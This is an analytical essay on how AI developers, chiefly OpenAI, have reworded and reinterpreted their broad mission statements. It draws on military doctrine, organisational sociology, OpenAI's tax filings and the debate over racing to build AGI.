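# How AI developers reinterpret vague mission statements

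## Mission statements, vagueness and delegated intent

A mission is an organisation's published statement of its purpose. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have missions that mention the good of humanity as a whole. The best known belongs to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which sets out the mission and the commitments that follow from it, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

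People have cited this sentence in support of opposing strategies. In the Charter, OpenAI derived from it both a need to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time but expected to publish less for safety reasons. In 2019 it cited the mission when it announced a for-profit arm and plans to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, from October 2025, presents a new corporate structure as a way to keep the mission at the centre, while critics quoted the same mission in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to argue that OpenAI had a legal duty to put the public before investors. Some of these positions are compatible, since a company can try to lead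 in capabilities and still promise to help a rival that gets ahead, but others are harder to reconcile.

A developer can change course by either rewording its mission or reinterpreting it. Reinterpreting means drawing a different course of action from the same text, or from what the developer says is the same meaning. OpenAI has both reworded and reinterpreted its mission. In a later account of its structure, it wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission.

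### Four missions side by side

In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states its purpose in nearly the same words as its certificates of incorporation. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeats its mission even on unlikely pages such as *Finding humour in AI*. Elon Musk's company xAI has been less consistent, but it has kept one phrase since its founding.

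| Developer | Core of the mission, in its own words | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation; a trust helps elect the board |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, a conventional for-profit company |
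| xAI | "understand the universe" | Subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX |

The mission statements differ more in their verbs than in their sentiments. OpenAI's names a result for the world and does not strictly require OpenAI to build anything. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's name an activity, building AI, and attach an adverb to it. A laboratory that gave up training models and turned to policy work might claim to serve OpenAI's mission, though the OpenAI Charter says policy work alone would not be enough. It would be much harder for that laboratory to claim to serve Google DeepMind's mission.

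xAI's mission of understanding the universe is vague enough to cover, on some reading, both a chatbot for scientists and a sentient sun. Fortune (2023) reported Musk's plan for a good AGI that would be "just trying to understand the universe". SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted Musk's new version of the joint mission, "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". The company took the name SpaceXAI in July, and Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, reported another name change in October. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* keeps the old slogan but describes a far more modest mission, to build tools that help researchers solve hard problems.

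All four missions are thin, meaning they rule out few courses of action. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) finds the aspirations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind remarkably similar despite small differences in framing. Lévesque uses a different line to represent OpenAI, the Charter's "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so even which sentence counts as the mission is partly the reader's choice. Anthropic's wording has also changed. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later one up to 2024 refers to the long-term benefit of humanity.

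The legal forms in the table matter because they determine who may overrule whom. A charity is a nonprofit organisation that must devote its assets to a public purpose and may not pay out profits to owners. A capped-profit company, a structure OpenAI devised for itself, pays investors and employees a limited return and passes the remainder to the nonprofit that controls it. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a legal duty to balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests, a duty that could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI's own forms, as OpenAI's *Our structure* and its earlier announcements give them, are these:

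- 2015: a charity
- 2019: a charity controlling a capped-profit company
- 2025: a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controlling OpenAI Group PBC

### Fixed intent and free execution

It is normal to hold a purpose constant while the means vary. The purpose is fixed intent, and execution is the choice of means by the people assigned to pursue it. Armies have built a method of command on this division. It goes back to Prussian reformers who realized, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the modern American version.

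A commander writes a short statement of intent, which may have three parts. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as holding a piece of ground. The end state is the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. Subordinates then decide how to achieve the intent. If the enemy does something unforeseen and the orders no longer make sense, subordinates have a duty to depart from them without asking first, provided they stay within the intent and report back when they can.

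The manual's example is a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push into the interior and damage the enemy's resources for war. He didn't give Sherman a plan of campaign, but left him "free to execute" the work in his own way. He also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within a week and restated the aim in his own words, so Grant could have caught a misreading before the campaign began.

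That exchange depends on conditions the Army spells out. Orders must be specific enough to give sufficient direction. Commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility, and they must check on subordinates and redirect them where necessary. Commanders and subordinates must also share an understanding of the situation and trust each other. Even the Army falls short of these conditions. In an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Stephen Townsend conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed from doctrine.

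OpenAI's mission sentence is suitably short by Army standards, under which an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. But it consists almost entirely of purpose. The Charter adds something like key tasks, including safety research, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. Neither text describes an end state in the Army's sense, which is a set of conditions that someone could check.

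The larger difference is that Grant wrote the intent and Sherman carried it out, whereas the people who carry out an AI developer's mission often wrote it and also interpret it. OpenAI does have a formal equivalent of the commander, since the Foundation's board appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. But when the 2025 structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, were also to sit on the company's board, with a second due to leave it within a year. Much the same people therefore gave the orders and received them. An Army officer in doubt can also consult the intent of the commander two levels up, whereas OpenAI places humanity above itself, and humanity has no way to ask the company for its plan.

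Anthropic's staff call the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", but someone has to interpret it, and for everyday decisions Anthropic's own managers and employees do so. Stockholders and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the board, which could correct a misinterpretation. State attorneys general can put outside pressure on a charity, as those of California and Delaware did with OpenAI. None of this resembles having a commander who wrote the order, remembers its purpose and is following the campaign.

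### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and missing priorities

Critics and defenders both call these missions vague. The word covers at least four ways a text can fail to settle what to do, and these need different remedies.

A term is vague in the strict sense when it has borderline cases. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a suitable rival that "comes close" to building AGI. A rival a month away is close and one ten years away is not, but no sharp line separates the two. OpenAI gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which removes most of the vagueness but does not settle whose estimate of the chance should count.

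An expression is ambiguous when it has several meanings. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* states the same mission but defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine could meet one definition but not the other. It might do most paid work, because so much of that work is routine, without being generally smarter than humans. Another machine might reason better than any human but be useless at jobs that need hands. Two people could agree on every fact about such a machine and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because they were using different definitions.

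An aim is general when many quite different means would serve it. Generality does not make an aim unclear, and delegation requires some of it. OpenAI said in the Charter that it would try to build AGI itself, "but will also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others". Building a system and helping somebody else build one are very different activities, and both fit the mission. Grant's letter was general in the same way.

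A mission may also name or imply several goods without ranking them. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI reads its mission as a reason to spread AI widely, so that power does not collect in a few companies, governments or individuals. It also wants powerful systems to remain safe and under human control. These two aims are compatible for most products, but they conflict when a model would help millions of people and also help a few of them do serious damage, and the mission sentence does not rank them. Publishing research raises the same problem. The Charter does contain one real ranking, in the stop-and-assist clause, where OpenAI put time for safety precautions above being first.

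A threshold fixes vagueness, a definition fixes ambiguity, and a ranking supplies missing priorities. Generality needs fixing only if one wants to take the choice of means away from the people carrying out the mission. In OpenAI's case, the opposing strategies described at the start mostly concern means and priorities. Even if everyone agreed on exactly what AGI is, they would still have to decide how much capital to raise, what to publish and what corporate form to take.

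### Official and operative goals

Sociologists had already noticed the same gap in ordinary organisations. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals, the purposes it announces, typically in a charter or an annual report, from its operative goals, the ends it pursues through its actual decisions. He argued that understanding how an organisation behaves requires looking at its operative goals, which are reflected in its operating policies.

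Perrow described official goals as "purposely vague and general" and named two things they omit: the many decisions about how to achieve the goal, and the priority of one goal over another. These omissions correspond to generality and missing priorities. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, used Perrow's phrase and explained that such goals are attractive because they usually offend nobody. His example is "All Americans are entitled to health care", which is easy to accept until someone turns it into an operative goal by specifying where the money will come from and what will be given up. Kerr observes that voters claim to want candidates who are frank about this but withhold support from those who are. A textbook treatment, OpenStax's *Goals or Outcome Statements*, likewise says that official goals are usually ambiguous and are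 meant to gain acceptance from an organisation's constituencies.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement contains both kinds of goal within a few lines. The official goal is that AGI should benefit everyone, and few people object to it. The operative goals that follow are large-scale cloud computing, talented staff and AI supercomputers. The arguments began over these goals, which cost money and commit the organisation to finding investors.

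Perrow also argued that an organisation's technology and stage of growth make certain tasks critical, such as raising capital, winning legitimacy, finding skills or coordinating the work. These tasks shape who holds power, and those who hold power set the range of operative goals. Perrow's main illustration was voluntary hospitals, so extending the argument to AI developers is conjecture. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than it could expect from donors. If Perrow's argument applies, the people able to raise that much would probably gain influence over what the organisation actually pursued, without any change to its official goal.

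*Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, a set of sociology course notes from the University of North Carolina, lists legitimacy as the purpose of official goals, and guiding decisions and judging performance as purposes of operative goals. This is in some tension with Anthropic's description of its mission as a final arbiter. If that is right, a mission can serve as an arbiter only after someone has turned it into something more specific.

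### Reasons to keep a mission vague

A more precise mission statement would not necessarily be better. In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, argued against the common advice that organisations should always try to be clear. People in organisations have several goals at once, often conflicting ones, and can communicate effectively without minimising ambiguity. Eisenberg called the deliberate use of ambiguity "strategic ambiguity", a term Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define as ambiguity in the communication of goals. One benefit he claimed for it is "unified diversity", in which people who disagree about particulars can work together under a statement that each accepts for different reasons. An AI laboratory may well need this. Someone who mainly fears an uncontrollable machine and someone who mainly fears a monopoly on a useful machine can both support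 the goal of AGI that benefits all of humanity, but they would probably not both accept a ranked list of priorities.

The other benefit Eisenberg describes is that ambiguity makes change easier, which matters to an organisation that expects to learn. In a 2025 letter to employees published by OpenAI, Altman recalled that the founders started without a detailed idea of how they would accomplish the mission. By 2019 they had concluded from experience that the most impressive systems used the most computing power. The Prussian argument about battle also applies to research, because if the founders had written a particular budget or research method into the mission, they would have had to break it or ignore what they had learned.

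There is a little evidence on when such flexibility helps. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) studies a cooperative whose ambiguous bylaws let members reinterpret its goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent, but whose ambiguous job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and caused a crisis. This is a single case, and a cooperative is very different from an AI company, but it suggests that an organisation can cope with an open-ended purpose more easily than with unclear responsibilities. For an AI developer with a vague mission, those responsibilities would include interpreting the mission.

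Eisenberg did not think all the effects of strategic ambiguity were benign. It also "preserves privileged positions" and amplifies whatever people already believe about the speaker, so that a trusted leader's vague statement gets a generous reading. Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* summarises Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, which took up a related worry that staff may be formally free to interpret an ambiguous statement but unable to voice their interpretation to people with power over them. OpenAI's early history is an example of unified diversity ending. According to Fortune, the seven people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they thought it was emphasising commercial products too much over safety. The mission they shared with the colleagues they disagreed with did not settle the disagreement.

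## How the wording of OpenAI's mission changed, 2015–2026

Anyone can find a rewording by comparing two versions of a text, but finding a reinterpretation requires knowing what the organisation did, or how it explained itself, while the text stayed the same.

OpenAI appears to have reinterpreted its mission when it began to seek investors. In every tax return up to the one for 2023, it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although from 2019 it was raising money from investors who expected a return. A rewording is cosmetic unless the old text ruled out an action that the new text permits.

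### The 2015 announcement

In its December 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. It also announced more specific plans to share any patents with the world, strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and build value "for everyone rather than shareholders".

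The copy of OpenAI's 2015 press release now on its website says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the release on the day it came out, and there the phrase ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending from OpenAI's site a day later. OpenAI therefore removed "safely" at some point, though it is unclear when or why. The current copy also has a newer Twitter handle and no contact address, so this may have been ordinary tidying. But the edit removed the condition that AI be distributed only as widely as is safe.

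OpenAI's application for tax exemption suggests how its founders understood their goal. According to TribLive's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it did not plan to play "any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities. These were plans rather than promises, and one person quoted in the story saw nothing wrong with a different structure developing later.

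### Nine tax returns

US charities describe their mission each year on a tax return called Form 990. This description has some legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists nine returns, for 2016 to 2024.

Each tax return is labeled with the year it covers, but OpenAI usually chose the wording much later. It signed the 2018 return in November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which republishes IRS data. It signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after announcing its new corporate structure.

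Siviq also reproduces the 2016 text, in which OpenAI repeated the goal from the announcement and wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It said it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The later returns changed this text as follows.

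| Return for | Change in the mission text |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Original text |
| 2018, 2019 | Larger community and open sharing removed |
| 2020 | "as a whole" removed after "humanity" |
| 2021 | "advance digital intelligence" becomes "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "help the world build" becomes "develop and responsibly deploy" |
| 2022, 2023 | "safely" added before "benefits humanity" |
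| 2024 | Everything replaced by one sentence |

OpenAI had never firmly promised open sharing. In its California charity registration, OpenAI (2017) wrote only that it "hopes" to build AI as part of a larger community and "wants" to share. Still, this was the only passage in the mission that dealt with secrecy. By the time OpenAI signed the return that omitted this passage, it had already predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, and it already had a for-profit arm.

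The 2020 edit looks minor, but the 2021 edit changed OpenAI's role from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying it. The 2021 edit also lowered the standard of success. The earlier returns committed OpenAI to the way "most likely to benefit" humanity, so it had to consider whether another course would probably do more good. In the 2021 return, which Intellispect reproduces, OpenAI wanted AI that "benefits humanity", and a system that did a moderate amount of good would qualify even if a better one was available. The description of AI also became more optimistic, changing from a technology that would "help shape the 21st century" to one with the potential for a "profound, positive impact".

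OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement for 2022. In a supplement to that year's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it also said that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, for instance by "following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2023 return, OpenAI still said these companies were legally bound to the mission but dropped both phrases. The mission statements are identical in the two years, so comparing them alone would not reveal this change.

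The nine returns contain six different texts and therefore five changes. In the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) counted six changes, but the article's own list shows six texts. The word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino wrote that it was in every filing before 2024. All eight returns before 2024 mentioned "safe AI technology", however, so the 2024 mission was the first to omit safety altogether.

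### Two missions at the same time

The sentence in the 2024 return was more than seven years old. OpenAI had used it in the Charter in April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as a new mission. The article described the mission as developing highly autonomous systems and left out benefiting humanity. In 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, used the sentence again in *The OpenAI Mission*.

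From 2018 until late 2025, OpenAI gave the public a short mission statement and the IRS a longer one. It sometimes used a third version, as in its 2020 return, where it gave the long text as its mission and then, on the same page, described the mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". That version requires somebody to develop AGI, which the Charter's sentence does not strictly do. OpenAI dropped the longer text, including its conditions, from its 2024 return.

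### Two explanations of the change

OpenAI (2024) explained the change in a post about its corporate structure on December 27, 2024. It quoted its 2015 goal, recalled that it had "rephrased" the mission when it set up the for-profit arm, and added, "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It kept to this position in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) called the charitable mission its "North Star" and wrote that its structure had evolved to pursue that mission. In a public statement the same month, OpenAI said that "our mission remains the same".

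The dates don't quite match this account. OpenAI dated the rephrasing to 2019, but the sentence in the Charter is from 2018. Altman signed the 2023 tax return, which included the clause about financial return, only six weeks before the December post described that clause as part of the past. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its mission remained the same, its most recent tax return still gave a different one.

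Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, gives a less favorable explanation in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He noticed that the 2024 return no longer contained "safely" or the clause about financial return, and concluded that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI ranks profits above product safety.

### Five actions under the 2016 and 2024 texts

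One way to test both explanations is to ask whether each text requires, allows or forbids five things an AI developer might do. This test ignores the Charter, charity law and everything else that binds OpenAI. Both texts state aims rather than rules, so "forbids" here means that OpenAI could not do the thing and still plausibly claim to be pursuing the mission as written.

| Action | 2016 text | 2024 text |
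|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Required | Allowed |
| Keeping models closed | Forbidden as a general policy | Allowed |
| Taking investors' money | Forbidden if it creates a need for returns | Allowed |
| Building AGI oneself | Allowed, as part of a larger community | Allowed |
| Releasing without safety tests | Forbidden by implication | Allowed for systems short of AGI |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that "plans and capabilities" are not the same as research papers or model files, and that a blog post about a model shares its capabilities in a sense. OpenAI could also have withheld a dangerous model under the 2016 text, which listed safe AI as a goal. But that text is hard to reconcile with routine secrecy.

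Whether investors constrain the charity depends on what they can demand. An investor who accepts a limited return and has no control might not constrain it at all. OpenAI seems to have relied on this argument after 2019. In its 2022 tax return, it explained that its partnership agreement had to give charitable purposes priority over maximising profits for the other participants. This defence became weaker as OpenAI needed more money. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that at the scale of capital it now required, investors "need conventional equity", and it proposed to change its structure accordingly. An organisation that has to restructure to attract investors is constrained by a need to generate financial return, at least in the ordinary sense.

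Both texts allow OpenAI to build AGI, but the mission in its returns for 2021 to 2023, "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence", comes close to requiring it. On this point, the mission became stricter for three years and then looser again, unless "ensure" in the later text implies a duty to build.

Neither text mentions safety tests. The 2016 text does mention safe AI technology, and a developer that released systems without checking them could hardly claim to be helping the world build it. The 2024 text implies some care about AGI itself, because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. But the sentence covers only AGI, so taken literally it doesn't apply to a chatbot or a video generator that falls short of AGI. OpenAI reads it more broadly. In the December 2024 post, it described the mission as "a continuous objective" and counted its early products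 as part of the promised benefits. That reinterpretation could make safety part of the mission for those products too, but the wording doesn't require anyone to accept it.

Four of the five verdicts changed to "allowed", so the mission now permits all five actions and does little to constrain OpenAI. In its 2018 tax return, OpenAI removed the passage on sharing, which made secrecy permissible. In its 2024 return, OpenAI removed the limits on investors' money and untested releases.

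OpenAI's claim to serve the same goal passes this test, because the aim in both texts is to benefit humanity. But the 2016 text also restricted how OpenAI could pursue that aim. OpenAI later took openness, finance and safety out of the fixed intent and left them to the people in charge of execution. It partly concedes this in the December post by admitting that the approach changed.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that the restrictions concerned means, which an organization should be free to change as it learns. This is a reasonable reply about finance, given what OpenAI had learned about the cost of AGI. Safety is different, because the post contains no argument that experience had made a commitment to it unnecessary. OpenAI even wrote there that the mission requires advancing "AI's capability, safety, and positive impact". The references to safety most likely disappeared because OpenAI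 replaced the whole text with the Charter's familiar sentence.

This also counts against part of Ebrahim's reading. The sentence dates from a time when OpenAI had no products to protect, so nobody wrote it to put profits above product safety. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI still refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and reports setting up a Safety and Security Committee for that purpose. A deletion is at most an implicit signal, and this one is hard to interpret. Ebrahim also cites a report in the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, but that is evidence about conduct and would matter whatever the mission said. Ebrahim's reading is better supported on finance, because OpenAI deleted the clause about financial return after explaining at length why it needed investors.

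Ebrahim has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the mission doesn't mention safety, outsiders will find it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for it. The 2025 restructuring agreements make this more pressing because they require directors of the new company to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, as Not For Private Gain (2026) describes. The group regards this requirement as the most important concession the two states obtained. It protects safety decisions from commercial pressure, but the mission that directors must consider no longer includes the word "safe". A director who wants to delay a risky product now has to argue that safety is part of benefiting humanity, whereas under the 2023 text the director could have quoted the mission.

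### The Charter and the 2026 principles

OpenAI has also changed the principles that it derives from the mission. On April 26, 2026, it published Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which repeats the one-sentence mission and then lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman doesn't mention the Charter. Because the mission is the same, Desmarais (2026) was wrong to call the document "a new mission statement" in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Desmarais also treated it as the successor to the 2018 Charter, which is understandable because the two documents have the same purpose. OpenAI introduced the Charter as the principles it uses "to execute on OpenAI's mission", and Altman introduced the new list as "the principles that guide our work".

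The Charter and Altman's principles give different instructions for carrying out the same mission. Altman's text omits the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", its promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, and its stop-and-assist clause. The nearest thing to that clause is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Altman also uses the principles to explain conduct that the Charter hardly anticipated, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which he presents as a consequence of believing in universal prosperity.

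There is not enough evidence to say that OpenAI has replaced the Charter. The day after Altman's post, Willison (2026) quoted the Charter as a current document in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and found it unchanged since at least March 2019. It was still on OpenAI's website in late June. OpenAI promised in the Charter that the document would guide the company throughout the development of AGI, and Altman did not withdraw that promise.

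The Charter's presence on OpenAI's website shows that OpenAI has not retracted it, but is weak evidence that anyone there still consults it, because a page can stay online through neglect. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* repeats the Charter's line that helping others to build AGI would also fulfil the mission. But the same page credits OpenAI's "unique capped-profit model" with driving its commitment to safety, months after OpenAI had given that model up.

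Altman promised in the new principles to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the five principles were meant to replace the Charter, OpenAI broke that promise in the same document, since Altman did not explain what had happened to the older commitments. If they weren't, OpenAI now has two sets of principles and has not explained which takes priority when they conflict.

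## "Ensure": does the mission call for building AGI first?

OpenAI has endorsed four ways to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity: building AGI itself, helping whoever is building it, pressing for rules that restrain every developer, and holding back its own work. In the Charter, it promised to try to build AGI directly and said that helping others to succeed would also fulfil the mission. In September 2026, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He added that OpenAI would "slow or stop" its own work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

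Only the choice to build gives OpenAI a reason to race, and even then nothing in the mission sentence requires it to finish first.

### From helping to building

In its tax returns up to the one for 2020, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and from the 2021 return on, it said it wanted to develop and deploy AI itself. The idea of building AGI first is older than either text. In an email of May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the email at length.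 Altman's plan for sharing AGI concerned who would own it, which was compatible with wanting to build it before anyone else.

In March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, it described its mission as "ensuring the creation and adoption of safe and beneficial AGI". Under that description, the mission fails unless somebody creates AGI. About three weeks later, Brockman told a podcast host that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The two statements are consistent, since somebody else could create AGI, but they suggest different priorities for a company deciding how much money to raise.

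In its Charter, OpenAI justifies building AI at all by saying that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. A developer can be on the cutting edge without being ahead of everyone else, so a duty to lead requires a further argument.

### The racing argument

That argument seldom appears in one place, but its parts are familiar:

1. AGI will come whether or not we build it.
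2. Whoever leads its development shapes how it turns out.
3. We are more careful than the rivals who would otherwise lead.
4. So a mission to make AGI go well requires us to lead.

The best argument that AGI is coming anyway is that one company changes little by abstaining when others have the money and the methods. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. If Altman and his colleagues had given up in 2015, Google would have carried on.

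But according to Hedley and colleagues, Google's subsidiary DeepMind was then the only major company explicitly trying to build AGI. By September 2026 the field had four leading laboratories. Two of the newcomers have roots in OpenAI, since Anthropic's founders worked there and Musk helped to found it before he started xAI. Other developers might have emerged without OpenAI, though there is no way to test this. Still, each developer that joins because AGI is coming anyway brings money, staff and pressure that make it come sooner, so the belief that AGI is coming anyway is partly self-fulfilling.

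The premise also conflates the claim that AGI will arrive eventually with the claim that it will arrive about as fast whatever any developer does. The second claim is much harder to believe. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. That would make little sense if they thought they couldn't affect the pace.

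The claim that the leader shapes the outcome is stronger. A developer decides how to test a model, when to release it and who may use it. Even Hedley and colleagues, who were trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring, accept that nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organisation building it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a good reason to have access to such models but a weaker reason to be first, because a laboratory a few months behind the leader can do much of the same research.

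A leader in a close race may also have little freedom to use its lead. OpenAI argued in November 2026 that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. If that is right, a leader keeps its influence only by doing what its rivals do. Altman also seems to have doubted the value of leading. In an April 2026 blog post that Desmarais quotes, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. A supporter of racing might answer that a developer has to have AGI before it can share it, but people doing the "crazy things" Altman describes would probably give the same justification.

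The third premise, that we are more careful than our rivals, could well be true of some developer, since developers differ in what they test and what they promise. OpenAI's best evidence used to be its structure. Hedley and colleagues agreed that control by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity was what most set OpenAI apart from competitors, but noted that it was then proposing to end that control, a proposal it later dropped. They also collected reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, had failed to give its safety team a promised 20% of its computing power, and had lobbied in private against regulation it supported in public. Opponents compiled this list, and there is no matching list for Google or Anthropic. It is evidence that OpenAI broke promises, but it does not show which developer is the most careful.

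The greater difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Altman made it about Google in 2015, and some of his colleagues later came to believe it about OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. In August 2026 Altman complained about people who are so nervous about AI's risks that they "feel a need to protect the world", a remark that SiliconANGLE took to be aimed at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two developers may both be more careful than a third, but they cannot all be right about each other. Each company is judging its own case, and a careless developer would find the argument as persuasive as a careful one would. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

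Even a developer that is more careful than its rivals can make things worse by joining the race to build AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI from the likely leader carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a more careful newcomer would cut this to 6% if it got there first, which it has a one-in-four chance of doing. By joining, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 10% to 9%. But if its arrival makes every developer hurry, and this adds two percentage points whoever wins, the overall risk rises to 11%. It is unknown whether the real numbers are anything like these, but the argument for racing leaves out the risk added by hurrying and holds only if that risk is small.

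The argument's conclusion is that the mission requires the company to lead. "Ensure" is a strong verb, and someone who has to ensure a result may feel unable to leave it to others. But if the aim is for the most careful developer to lead, a company that is not the most careful should help the one that is. Hedley and colleagues make this point about the national version of the argument, in which an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one. They write that OpenAI could serve that aim by offering its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman wrote that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". If he is right, leading is not enough to fulfil the mission, and the case for leading has to rest on how much it helps.

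### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI had already accepted part of this objection in 2018. The OpenAI Charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

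This is an unusual promise for a company, and it is more specific than anything in the mission. It also contains many undefined terms.

| Wording | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | Whose values the project must share |
| "safety-conscious" | Whether a published safety policy is enough, or the project needs a record of keeping to it |
| "before we do" | Whether the promise applies when OpenAI is equally close |
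| "success" | Building AGI at all, or building it first |
| "stop competing" | Whether OpenAI would end only its AGI research or also withdraw its products |
| "start assisting" | Whether help means staff, computing power, trade secrets or money |

Whether the promise applies depends on what "success" means. If four laboratories are level, each might have an 80% chance of building AGI within two years but only a 25% chance of being first. All four would meet the better-than-even threshold if success means building AGI, but none would if it means building it first. The tighter the race, the less likely it is that any single project has a better-than-even chance of winning, so on the second reading the promise would not apply in the kind of race that OpenAI said it feared.

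OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a rival qualifies. Presumably it would decide for itself, when it had the most to lose by saying yes. The racing argument is again an obstacle, because a company convinced that it is more careful than all its rivals is unlikely to consider any of them safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. The rival would also have to accept the help, and it might not want a competitor's engineers working there.

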